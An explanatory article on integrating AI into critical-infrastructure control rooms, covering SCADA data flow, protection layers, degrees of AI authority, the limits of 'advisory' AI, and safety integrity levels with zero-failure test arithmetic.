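# AI in critical-infrastructure control rooms: assurance, testing and fallback

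## What a control room does and where AI enters it

A control room is where operators watch and steer infrastructure in real time. Power grids, water works, railways, pipelines, chemical plants and air traffic services all have control rooms, and most run day and night. People often call the room an operation centre when the infrastructure is a network or fleet spread over a wide area. Operators rarely touch the equipment. They work through operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers distinguish OT from the information technology (IT) used in offices.

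Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, traces AI in control rooms back to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that imitated a specialist through if-then rules. AI now does a wider range of jobs. It forecasts demand, sorts alarms, advises operators and, in some places, sends commands to equipment. The closer a job comes to controlling equipment, the more evidence the AI's owner has to provide before switching it on.

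Kroposki divides a grid operator's work into scheduling the day before, dispatching power stations during the day, and handling emergencies when something breaks. He says operators most need assistance in emergencies, which is also when a wrong answer does the most harm.

### From a sensor to the screen and back

An instrument transformer in a substation scales down the current in a transmission line to a level that a protective relay or meter can measure and turn into a number. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a rugged computer at the same site, collects that number along with others. In a factory or waterworks, a programmable logic controller (PLC) often does the same job and also runs the local machinery.

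The number then travels by fibre, radio, telephone line or satellite to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers field measurements and sends commands to remote equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's main reference on the subject, describes a control server that requests data from each field site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. (A 2026 draft successor with the same title is open for comment until 30 November 2026.) The server stores each reading, compares it with its limits and shows it on the operator's display. Field alarms can interrupt this cycle. NERC, the body that writes reliability rules for the North American grid, treats a scan interval longer than six seconds as a violation for the data that grid operators use to balance supply and demand (*Reliability Standard BAL-005-1*).

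A command travels the same path in reverse. The operator selects a circuit breaker on the screen and confirms the action, the server passes the command to the RTU, and the RTU energises the mechanism that opens the breaker. The next poll returns the breaker's new position and the new currents, which show the operator that the action worked.

An AI in the control room normally works from the same polled data, which is some seconds old, has gaps where no sensor is installed, and stops updating if the communications link fails.

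Automatic control loops make many adjustments without the control room. NIST describes the basic loop as a sensor, a controller and an actuator (a valve, motor or breaker), with the controller adjusting the actuator to hold a measurement near its target, or set point. These loops repeat every few milliseconds to every few minutes. The operator's usual role is to choose the set point.

### Layers of protection and the time each has

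The layers are easier to see in a storage tank than in a power line. An ordinary control loop keeps the liquid level at its set point. If the level rises anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator has a few minutes to find out why and close a valve. If it rises further, a separate safety system automatically stops the inlet pump. If that also fails, a wall around the tank contains the spill.

Stopping the pump is a safety function, an action that must work to prevent harm. The layers protect people only to the extent that they fail independently, so engineers have traditionally given the safety system its own sensors, logic and actuators. NIST notes that such systems historically had no connection to the ordinary controls, and that some modern products combine the two. An AI that adjusts the set point, filters the alarms and also feeds the safety logic would put the same software in three layers.

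On a power grid, the timescales are much further apart. When a line short-circuits, a relay detects the fault and signals the breaker to open within tens of milliseconds. NIST includes relays among the devices whose local programming lets them act without instructions from the control centre. An operator, or an AI that polls every few seconds, would be too slow to replace them.

Losing a large power station starts a slower sequence. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) describes primary control as the immediate, local response of generators and motors to a change in frequency. A central system provides secondary control, correcting the imbalance between supply and demand over minutes. Tertiary control then rearranges generation and reserves. Planners have hours to prepare for the next day.

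Overloads fall in the range where people can act. A line carrying too much current heats up, and the metal expands and sags, but this takes time, so operators give each line several ratings according to how long the load will last. ISO New England's *Operating Procedure No. 19* (2025), from the grid operator of the north-eastern United States, uses four:

- a normal rating, which the line can carry continuously
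- a long-time emergency rating, good for 12 hours in summer or 4 in winter
- a short-time emergency rating, good for 15 minutes
- a drastic action limit, good for 5 minutes

In neighbouring New York, NYISO's *Transmission Facility Ratings* also reserves the short-term rating for periods of fifteen minutes or less, and accepts that such use may shorten the equipment's life. NYISO's *Emergency Operations Manual* (2023) gives operators 30 minutes to bring a line's load back within its normal rating if it exceeds that rating but not the long-time one. In worse cases the limits are 5 and 10 minutes. Operators may go as far as lowering the voltage and cutting off customers.

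### The kinds of AI involved

The fullest official account of AI in this setting is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued in December 2025 with agencies from six other countries. Its definitions separate machine learning, language models and agents from older statistical methods and fixed automation. Newer American documents may use a different term for the same technologies. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

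**Predictive models** learn a relationship from past data and apply it to new data. They can use temperature, weekday and recent demand to estimate tomorrow's load, or vibration readings to estimate whether a generator will fail. CISA gives a hypothetical example of a utility that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and a 25% cut in downtime. The model only outputs a number or a label, which people or other programs may then act on.

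**Optimisers** search for the best action under stated constraints. A grid operator might use one to find the cheapest pattern of generation that keeps every line within its rating. Optimisers need not involve learning, and anyone can check the answer against the constraints, provided the mathematical model of the grid is right. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions repeatedly, usually in a simulator, receives a score for each outcome, and gradually settles on a policy that scores well. The trained policy answers very fast, but it learned to stay within limits by losing points for breaking them, which is a weaker safeguard than a constraint in an equation.

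**Language models** take in and produce text. In a control room they can search procedures, summarise a shift log or explain a cluster of alarms. Kroposki's laboratory is developing eGridGPT, which couples a language model to a digital twin (a simulation that engineers keep in step with the real grid) and presents recommendations to the operator. CISA notes that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers, and that the models can produce plausible falsehoods. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

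**AI agents** are programs in which a model chooses and carries out steps, often by calling other tools. Kroposki shows one called SEA-IT, designed for alarm floods, which he puts at 1,000 alarms an hour. In his example, the agent checks the alarm database and operating instructions, detects that lines are overloading, and proposes re-running the power-flow calculation. The operator answers yes or no at each step. His slides present a design without trial results, and the designers could remove the yes-or-no prompt.

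### Where these tools sit

Engineers commonly map industrial networks with the Purdue model, which ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process, from Level 0, which touches the process, to the business systems at Levels 4 and 5. The table below lists AI uses by level from CISA's guidance, and the last column adds the equivalent in a transmission control room.

| Level | What it contains | AI uses CISA lists | On a power grid |
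|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data | Instrument transformers, breakers |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state | RTUs, relays |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA and operator displays | Early warning of equipment faults | SCADA server, operator's screen |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Data archives, operations support | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators | Forecasting, switching advice |
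| 4 and 5, enterprise | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of exported data | Reports, long-range planning |

The agencies say that predictive models are typically used at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5. eGridGPT and SEA-IT do not fit that pattern, since both would bring language models to the operator's desk.

Level alone is a rough guide to risk, because an advisory tool at Level 3 can do as much damage as a controller at Level 1 if operators carry out whatever it recommends. The direction of data flow matters more. CISA encourages designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access back in. A forecasting tool can work under that arrangement, but one that operates breakers needs a path inward. How much authority it has over that path is a separate decision from where the software runs.

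### Why office software habits fail here

Restarting a program that hangs is routine in an office, but NIST's comparison of IT and OT warns that rebooting may be unacceptable where a process runs continuously, and that operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Updates also need thorough testing before they are installed, so an AI supplier used to shipping a new model every few weeks will find it hard to keep up that pace.

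Control rooms also have stricter deadlines than offices, where a late answer from a program is only an annoyance. A switching recommendation is worthless if it arrives after a 15-minute emergency has ended. CISA warns that AI may not meet the timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when the AI is actively involved in control.

The age of the equipment also limits what AI can run on it. NIST gives office components a life of three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Many OT components lack the memory or computing power for anything beyond their original task, and some run operating systems that their makers no longer support. Hosting the models remotely is difficult too. Kroposki reports that the North American grid's security rules currently allow no cloud service for this work, which is one reason his laboratory wants models that run on the operator's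 own premises.

The events that matter most are rare. According to Kroposki, demand reached 69 gigawatts during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, compared with 57 in a typical winter and 67 in the extreme-winter case. A model trained on ordinary winters would have had almost no similar data to learn from. Failures also spread. NIST describes a case in which a broken microwave link cuts off a SCADA system's monitoring and control, which causes a large generator to go offline. A substation then loses power, and the imbalance grows into a regional blackout that also stops water treatment and fuel pipelines.

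Finally, operators often cannot make a system safe by switching it off. They can drain and cool many chemical processes, but a grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares the grid to a tank whose water level must stay within very tight limits while customers draw from it and pumps refill it. The level stands for frequency, normally 60 cycles per second in North America, and it falls as soon as demand exceeds supply. Switching the grid off as a precaution would cause the blackout that operators are there to prevent. They can switch off an AI, but a person or another system has to take over its work immediately.

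### An overloaded line and fifteen minutes

Imagine a transmission control room responsible for a small triangle of lines. Power enters at substation A. Town B draws 600 megawatts (MW) and town C draws 300. Lines join A to B, A to C, and B to C, all with the same electrical impedance, though the A–C line is older and carries less. Lightning has just knocked out a second line between A and C, and its relay has disconnected it correctly. The figures are invented:

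| Line | Normal rating (MW) | 15-minute rating (MW) | Flow now (MW) | Flow if B–C opens (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 800 | 950 | 500 | 600 |
| A–C | 350 | 420 | 400 | 300 |
| B–C | 350 | 420 | 100 | 0 |

The lines' impedances determine how the power divides. With three equal lines, the flow from A to B must equal the flow from A to C plus the flow from C to B (500 = 400 + 100). So 100 MW bound for town B flows through C and overloads the A–C line. That line's 400 MW load is above its normal rating but within its 15-minute rating. An alarm sounds, and the operator has about 15 minutes to respond.

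Brattle's *Remedial Action Schemes RAS to Quickly and Affordably Connect New Generation* (2026) describes the danger that an overloaded line will trip and shift its load to other lines, which may then trip too. If A–C trips, all 900 MW shifts to A–B, which can carry that much for another 15 minutes. If A–B then trips, both towns lose power.

ISO New England's procedure lists several remedies, including changing the output of power stations, adjusting transformers that steer the flow, and switching transmission elements. The AI in this control room proposes switching. It recommends opening the healthy line between B and C, which ends the detour and relieves the overloaded A–C line by bringing its flow down to 300 MW.

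Opening B–C also leaves town C dependent on a single line, so any fault on A–C cuts off the town's 300 MW at once. With B–C closed, C would still get power through B after the same fault. Whether opening B–C is worth this risk depends on the weather, how soon the damaged line can return, whether C has a hospital, and whether the breaker that the screen shows as closed really is closed. Some of this information is in the SCADA data, but the operator has to know or find out the rest.

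An operator hardly needs AI to deal with three lines, but in a region with 200 switchable elements, there are 1,313,400 ways to choose three to operate. Kroposki gives 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes as the scale of an automated outage study. At that pace, checking every combination would take 27 days. A trained model could pick out a few dozen promising candidates in seconds, leaving the remaining minutes to simulate them properly.

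Grid companies already use automatic switching against overloads, without machine learning. Their remedial action schemes detect "predetermined System conditions" and automatically take corrective action, according to the NERC definition quoted by Brattle. Engineers work out each condition and response in advance. The case for the AI rests on combinations of conditions that nobody has worked out, where the operator has no prepared answer to compare with the AI's.

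## How much authority the AI is given

The control room with the overloaded A–C line could connect its AI to the breaker between B and C in several ways. The model and its training might be identical in every case. What differs is the AI's authority, meaning what it may do with its output. Five degrees cover most control-room uses:

- Inform: the AI describes or forecasts the situation and proposes nothing. It shows that A–C will stay above its normal rating for the next hour.
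- Advise: the AI proposes an action, and the operator carries it out with the ordinary controls. It recommends opening B–C, and the operator finds that breaker on the screen and sends the command.
- Act with approval: the AI prepares the command and sends it once the operator confirms.
- Act unless vetoed: the AI announces the command and sends it after a set time, say 60 seconds, unless the operator cancels.
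- Act alone: the AI sends the command without waiting for anyone, and may or may not report it.

Suppose the AI concludes that a breaker should open while the operator is on the telephone. The breaker stays closed if the AI only informs, advises or needs approval, but opens if the AI acts alone or acts unless vetoed. Engineers call an arrangement a closed loop when the AI's output reaches equipment without a person approving each action, so a veto system is a closed loop even with someone watching it. A supervisor who can override a machine has a different job from one whose approval is part of the decision, and *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, also treats this distinction as crucial.

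### Two scales compared

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a much-cited ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 to level 10 it acts by itself, and the levels differ in how much it reports to the person afterwards.

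The work can also be split into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of authority. This helps when assessing tools that look harmless. An alarm filter chooses no switching actions, so it scores 1 for choosing an action. But if it hides 900 of 1,000 alarms without asking, it decides alone which alarms the operator sees.

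The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses four broad levels, set out in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with limited or no human intervention in real time. The two scales divide the range of authority differently, so the matches below are approximate.

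| Degree | Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 1 for choosing actions, often far higher for gathering and analysis | 0 or 1 |
| Advise | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Act with approval | 5 | Between 1 and 2 |
| Act unless vetoed | 6 | 2 |
| Act alone | 7 to 10 | 2 if a person supervises and can override, otherwise 3 |

EASA's scale, unlike the older one, accounts for how people and software share tasks, and its 2024 guidance divides Level 2 on that basis. The division of tasks is fixed in advance at Level 2A but can change during the operation at Level 2B, as when the software takes over control of an aircraft's speed while the pilot keeps control of its attitude and trim. No task may belong to both the person and the software at once. In a control room, a 2A system might always adjust the transformers and leave the breakers to the operator. A 2B system could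 swap those jobs with the operator during an emergency, so operators would always have to know which jobs were theirs.

The definitions of EASA's levels have also changed. Aviation Today (2021) described Level 3 as AI that makes decisions and takes actions that humans can override. Human oversight of automatic action now belongs to Level 2. In the draft guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, Level 3 covers operations where the human is remotely present or absent. Formal rules lag behind the draft, since the rulemaking proposal that Unmanned Airspace reported prepares requirements only for Levels 1 and 2. Buyers should therefore ask for the date of any brochure that uses the term "Level 3".

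Both scales measure who decides but not how much damage a bad decision does. Parasuraman and his colleagues treated the severity of a bad outcome as a separate question to settle when choosing a level. EASA also treats severity separately, using an assurance level that rises with the harm a failure could cause, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the draft.

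### Where current systems stand

Most of the AI that grid operators describe publicly informs human decisions rather than making them. ERCOT manages the grid for about 90% of the electricity demand in Texas. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools already in use. One estimates how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other estimates how much power large flexible customers will draw. Each day the tools retrain seven models on the previous ten days of data and average their forecasts. They update hourly and forecast up to a week ahead.

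In what ERCOT calls a typical week, the forecast for large customers was off by 6.6% on average, or 185 megawatts. Between 4 and 7 in the evening, the error rose to 16%, or 449 megawatts. The battery forecast was more accurate in those hours than over the whole week, so the evening problem is specific to the large-customer forecast and can't be seen in its weekly average.

ERCOT is also developing a tool that flags suspicious market prices. ERCOT traced most of these prices to incorrect data entering its dispatch software. Some of the possible later uses it lists would give AI more authority, including language models that recommend emergency actions such as cutting off customers. ERCOT calls its assessment of the listed uses preliminary.

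ERCOT, citing the 2024 NERC white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, reports that adoption across the industry ranges from minimal to full integration. "Full integration" does not specify how much authority the AI has. A fully integrated forecast might appear on a screen or go straight into the program that schedules power stations.

Sharma and Pursiainen describe robots that crawl through water and wastewater works, in places people cannot safely enter, and report on the structure's condition. Such a robot may steer itself, but authority here means authority over the infrastructure, so the robot's authority is only to inform.

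The largest new case is in air traffic, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is buying a planning system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories). It analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict traffic flows and find conflicts before flights depart. The FAA announced the supplier, Air Space Intelligence, in June and promised that the system would identify delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance" (*MODERN SKIES*, 2026). SMART's role is advisory, because airlines, other operators and the FAA would then agree on routes and departure times, with SMART updating its recommendations during the day.

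In May, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reported that one participant in the FAA's SMART project said it was not focused on "safety critical functions". Two of the three companies then working on the project, Thales and Air Space Intelligence, told Ogozalek and Pawlyk that SMART would not replace controllers in the second-by-second decisions that keep flights safe. The third, Palantir, declined to comment. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes SMART as a planning layer and says controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

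Leaving those decisions to controllers does limit the harm SMART can do. If SMART sends too many flights towards one storm-bound airport, controllers can hold or reroute them, and the usual result is delay. But that protection only works if controllers have the capacity to absorb the extra traffic, and if their radar and procedures work without SMART. SMART is also part of a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which the FAA intends to be the backbone of its national command centre. That system will help managers reroute flights around severe weather, so a fault there would leave less time to respond than a bad forecast for next month.

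The FAA scheduled SMART's initial operations for autumn 2026, so in early October it is at most a few weeks into service. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, put the contract at $875 million and discussed Flyways, a tool from the same supplier that Alaska Airlines has used since 2021. Flyways suggests routes, and the airline's dispatchers decide. The airline credits it with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year. Sceptics mentioned by Rose doubt that software for one airline's dispatchers will scale to the whole national airspace.

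At the highest level of authority, machine learning already controls cooling equipment in some data centres and parts of some chemical plants in closed loop, within limits kept separate from the model.

### "The AI only advises"

An advisory AI's failures are harmless only if the operator can judge the advice, has the time and independent information to do so, and will refuse bad advice. Control rooms are told that such failures are harmless simply because the AI only advises. This is a stronger form of the reassurance that airline dispatchers needed about Flyways. Bret Peyton, who runs network operations at Alaska Airlines, told Rose that dispatchers took time to accept it as a decision-making aid that would not "run rogue".

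Judging advice is often easier than producing it. Nobody can search a million combinations of switching actions by hand, but an operator can run one proposed combination through a power-flow simulation and see whether any line exceeds its rating. This is not true when no such test exists, as with a forecast of tomorrow evening's demand, which an operator can only compare with another forecast. ERCOT hopes that explainable AI, which shows which inputs drove a result, will help experts trust such models, but knowing that temperature drove a forecast does not show whether the forecast is right.

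A–C's rating gives the operator about 15 minutes to respond. If it takes one minute to notice the alarm, five to call the substation and three to do the switching, the operator has six left to decide what to do. Several alarms at once can use up those six minutes.

The operator's screen and the AI usually draw on the same SCADA data, so the screen does not provide an independent check on the AI's advice. If a faulty sensor reports the A–C breaker as closed when it is open, both will be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will be no stronger evidence than the sensor reading alone. The operator could get independent evidence by telephoning someone standing beside the breaker.

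Giving the AI only an advisory role assumes that operators will refuse bad suggestions, but a good tool makes refusal less likely. Peyton said the dispatchers came round quickly once they saw results, which is a reasonable response to a tool that works. After a thousand good suggestions, though, they are less likely to resist a rare bad one. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated recommendations without checking, adds to the problem. So does blame, since an operator who rejects advice that turns out to be right has to justify that decision.

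The operator stops a bad recommendation only if all four premises hold. Suppose each holds for 95% of bad recommendations, independently of the others. The operator then stops 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%, and nearly one in five gets through. In practice the premises may not be independent, because one emergency can take away time, information and composure together. Whatever the exact figure, the operator will miss some bad recommendations from an AI that "only advises".

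The argument also leaves out missed warnings. An operator's ability to refuse bad advice doesn't help when the AI fails to give a warning. If the control room has come to rely on the AI to flag overloads, an overload it misses may go unnoticed until the line trips.

The International Society of Automation's *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) uses an invented incident to show how AI advice can fail even when an operator has hours to consider it. Equipment suppliers and other specialists prepared the briefing with Tim Roxey, a former NERC security chief, and it is not the society's official position. In the example, an operator named Jim sets the maximum load for an electric-vehicle charging station. His AI assistant recommends limits from a day-ahead forecast, and he accepts them. The forecast is wrong, the chargers draw more than the local line can supply, and the line disconnects.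 Jim's system had no link to the live SCADA data that would have exposed the mistake.

### A forecast nobody approves, and thirty seconds to accept

A forecast can also go directly into reserve scheduling. For example, the control room's software might predict at noon that towns B and C will need 840 MW at 6 p.m. the next day. A scheduling program then adds a 5% reserve and orders 882 MW of generation. If demand turns out to be 900 MW, supply is 18 MW short.

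No one judged the forecast or had the chance to refuse it, so none of the four premises holds. In effect, the model alone set the quantity of reserves, though the supplier may still call the forecast advisory because it operates no breaker. The forecast came thirty hours before the shortage, but if no one noticed the problem until half past five, only half an hour was left. That might be enough time for a fast-starting gas turbine to help, but not for a large steam plant.

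ERCOT's figures suggest that a planner who held 185 MW in reserve to cover the average weekly error for large customers would cover only about two-fifths of the average evening error. ERCOT says that it currently calculates its reserve needs once a year, and it lists machine learning only as a possible way to forecast them. It also reports that some errors in its market data could go undetected for more than six months, so people might not spot a bad input in time.

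In the opposite case, the AI recommends opening B–C and gives a human operator 30 seconds to accept. A computer could run 16 scenarios in that time at the pace Kroposki gave for automated outage studies, but the operator could not phone the substation or find out about the hospital. If the server polls each site every 60 seconds, the offer may expire before a single new reading arrives. The operator can accept or decline the recommendation but can hardly check it, so the premises about judgment and independent information fail along with the one about time.

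If the proposal lapses when the 30 seconds run out, the operator has lost a suggestion and can still look for another remedy. If the command goes out instead, the operator has only a veto, even though the supplier calls the system advisory. The metal of the A–C line allows 15 minutes, so the 30-second limit comes from the software's design, and the designer may be able to lengthen it.

### Should there be a fixed line?

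Roxey and the suppliers want regulators to draw a "bright line" between AI that can act alone and AI that needs a human to decide, based on the type of AI and the criticality of the system it controls. Generative AI, which includes language models, can give varying answers, so they would keep a human "command broker" to decide on each action in important systems. They regard other machine learning as deterministic (the same input gives the same output) and would let it act alone.

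| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI | Deterministic machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as reactor safety systems or high-impact grid systems | Guides the operator, takes no action by itself | May act alone |
| Middle | Informs the operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | May take limited actions by itself | May act alone |

With a fixed line, suppliers know what they may sell, and an inspector can check whether a language model has a path to a breaker without estimating how often it errs. The group also argues that companies hesitate to invest because they lack regulatory guidance. Finally, a fixed line makes it harder to give up control gradually. The briefing recounts a speculative story in which operators find AI tools helpful, come to depend on them, and eventually give them control of the breakers because the tools have proved faster and less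 error-prone. Each step seems sensible to the people taking it, but a rule set beforehand forces them to stop and justify the next one.

The problem is where this line is drawn. Determinism makes a system repeatable, which helps testers, but the system can still make the same error every time. Jim's forecast came from a support vector machine, an older machine-learning method on the permitted side of the line, and it still overloaded the feeder. The group requires testing, yet its background chapter explains that even conventional industrial software grew too large for formal proof. The chapter also says that machine-learning models can adjust themselves during use, and a model that does so is no longer the one the engineers tested. EASA's 2024 guidance is stricter on this point and covers only models that stay frozen after approval.

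The briefing's examples of safe autonomy are also weak evidence that a trained network would be safe. They come from nuclear plants, where circuit boards and later small digital controllers have long shut down reactors without an operator. The briefing groups these devices with machine learning and calls them neural networks "of sorts", but their good record is for fixed safety logic.

Sharma and Pursiainen object to fixed divisions more generally. Drawing on international standards work, they would allow more autonomy only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. They would automate balancing that must happen within milliseconds, require approval for restoring service or reconfiguring a network, and let one system change modes as conditions change. Their scheme suits a grid, where some actions must happen too fast for any command broker to handle. However,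 no trial supports it, and people will dispute what counts as "in time" after an accident.

On balance, the case for barring generative AI from operating critical equipment alone is stronger than the case for allowing other machine learning to do so on the grounds that it is deterministic. The ban sacrifices little while nobody can show that generative AI is reliable enough. The argument from determinism doesn't address what happens when the system is wrong.

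### Classify by the worst effect and the time left

EASA's September paper offers a better starting point. A tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. Similarly, ERCOT notes that once a critical decision depends on data, the data's security and redundancy may need to change, even if the data was harmless before.

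A control room should classify an AI by the worst effect of a wrong or missing output and by the time available to correct it, regardless of what the supplier calls it. The assessment should cover every output the software can produce, including unexpected ones. The time available runs from when someone would realistically notice the error to when the harm can no longer be avoided. If that is too short for a person to check the output and act, the control room should require the same evidence and limits as for an AI that acts alone.

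This rule changes how the switching adviser is assessed. It usually recommends opening B–C, which leaves town C dependent on one line. But it could also recommend opening A–B, which would push all 900 MW onto A–C, a line with a 15-minute rating of 420 MW, and both towns could lose power within minutes. If the AI makes no recommendation and nobody else notices the overload, A–C may trip and leave both towns dependent on A–B. Requiring the operator's approval protects against the bad recommendation when the operator has a separate power-flow check and ten minutes to use it. If the operator has no separate check and only 30 seconds to respond to a prompt, the tool belongs in the same class as one wired to the breaker, even though it is labelled advisory.

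## How reliable the AI must be, and whether tests can show it

Once a control room treats its switching adviser like software wired to the breaker, it has to decide how often the adviser may fail, and then find evidence that it stays within that limit. A supplier may offer an accuracy figure, such as 99%. One wrong answer in 100 would be excellent for a demand forecast and poor for an emergency pump trip. Accuracy also leaves out four other properties, and the adviser could fail on any one of the five while doing well on the rest:

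| Property | What it measures | How the adviser could fail on this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that are right | In one overload out of five it recommends the second-best action, though every recommendation is safe and on time |
| Reliability | How long it runs without failing, in stated conditions | The program crashes every few hours and restarts within two seconds |
| Availability | Share of time it is ready for use | Engineers take it offline every weekend, but it never fails on a weekday |
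| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable harm | It opens B–C exactly as its specification requires, but the specification left out the hospital in town C |
| Resilience | Ability to keep working, or recover quickly, after a disturbance | After years of faultless service, a storm cuts one data feed, and engineers need two days to get the adviser running again |

The right measure of reliability depends on what the software does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest a failure rate for software that controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on demand for software that acts only in an emergency. Availability suits services where the loss grows with the length of the outage. They mention an American air traffic computer that may be unavailable for no more than three seconds a year. But they add that a yearly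 total can mislead, because frequent short outages are probably more dangerous than rare long ones. An alarm filter needs separate figures for false alarms and missed alarms.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of permitted failure probability. The International Electrotechnical Commission defined the bands in IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC (2003) applied them to process plants, such as refineries, in the first edition of IEC 61511:

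| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
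| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The trip that stops a pump before a tank overflows works on demand. It may go unused for years, and its failure does harm only if the level rises while the trip is broken. The last column covers functions that run continuously, where a failure can itself create the danger. IEC tells process plants to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

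The numerical targets for safety integrity levels (SILs) suit hardware that wears out, such as valves, better than software. IEC distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a design error, and recur until the design is changed. Software failures, including a learned model's mistakes, are systematic, and IEC notes that this part of safety integrity usually can't be quantified. In practice, a SIL determines which methods programmers use, with stricter methods at higher levels. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about how reliable those methods make a system.

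### What an ordinary control system may claim

IEC 61511 puts two limits on a plant's ordinary control system. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the American committee for this standard since 1994, reads out the current wording in a podcast. A risk analysis may not assume that the control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the plant also counts the control system as a layer of protection, Kenexis gives the most it may claim as a tenfold cut in risk. (The 2003 edition said "below 10", and the current one allows exactly 10.)

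Marszal admits that a rate of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for each control loop is pessimistic. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, which is more than plants see. He defends the figure because it is the threshold for SIL 1, so anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming a SIL 1 controller and should do the work to build one. Staff can also change ordinary control loops without the formal checks that apply to a safety system.

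An AI that adjusts set points or watches for trouble would normally sit in this layer. Suppose a company accepts one tank overflow in 10,000 years and assumes that the controls fail once in 10 years. The other layers must then cut the risk by a factor of 1,000. If an AI monitors the level separately from the failed controls, the company can credit it with a factor of 10, and the pump trip must supply the remaining factor of 100, the most that SIL 1 covers. But if the AI caused the overfill by choosing a bad set point, it gets no credit, and the trip must supply the full factor of 1,000, the most that SIL 2 covers.

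A supplier has to design its AI to the safety standard to claim a risk-reduction factor above 10, and quoting 99.99% accuracy is no substitute. Even a factor of 10 requires documentation, regular testing and independence from whatever started the event. Putting the AI in the same controller as the safety trip won't save money, because IEC requires any software that could harm a safety function to meet that function's safety integrity level (SIL).

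IEC 61511 covers process plants, so it does not bind a transmission control room. Its approach would still suit one. The AI would count as ordinary control equipment until someone proved that it was more reliable.

### How long a test without failures must last

Suppose software fails at a constant average rate of r failures an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), which shrinks as the test gets longer. If the true rate is r or worse, the software has at most this chance of passing the test by luck. A tester who wants confidence C has to push the chance down to 1 − C, so e^(−rt) must be no more than 1 − C. Solving for t gives the zero-failure rule:

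t = ln(1/(1 − C)) / r

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a given limit takes a failure-free run of ln(20), or about 3, divided by that limit. For a limit of 1 failure per 100,000 hours, the run must last about 300,000 hours, or 34 years.

The rule for functions used on demand has the same logic. If each demand has a probability p of failure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the tester again needs this to be no more than 1 − C. The table gives the least evidence that would place a function in each band at 95% confidence:

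| To enter | Successful demands in a row | Continuous running without failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 34,000 years |

The 95% means that software which fails too often would pass such a test no more than one time in 20. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the software is good enough.

One failure during the 34-year test would extend it to 54 years, provided the engineers don't change the software. They would probably want to repair it, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures seems able to rule this out.

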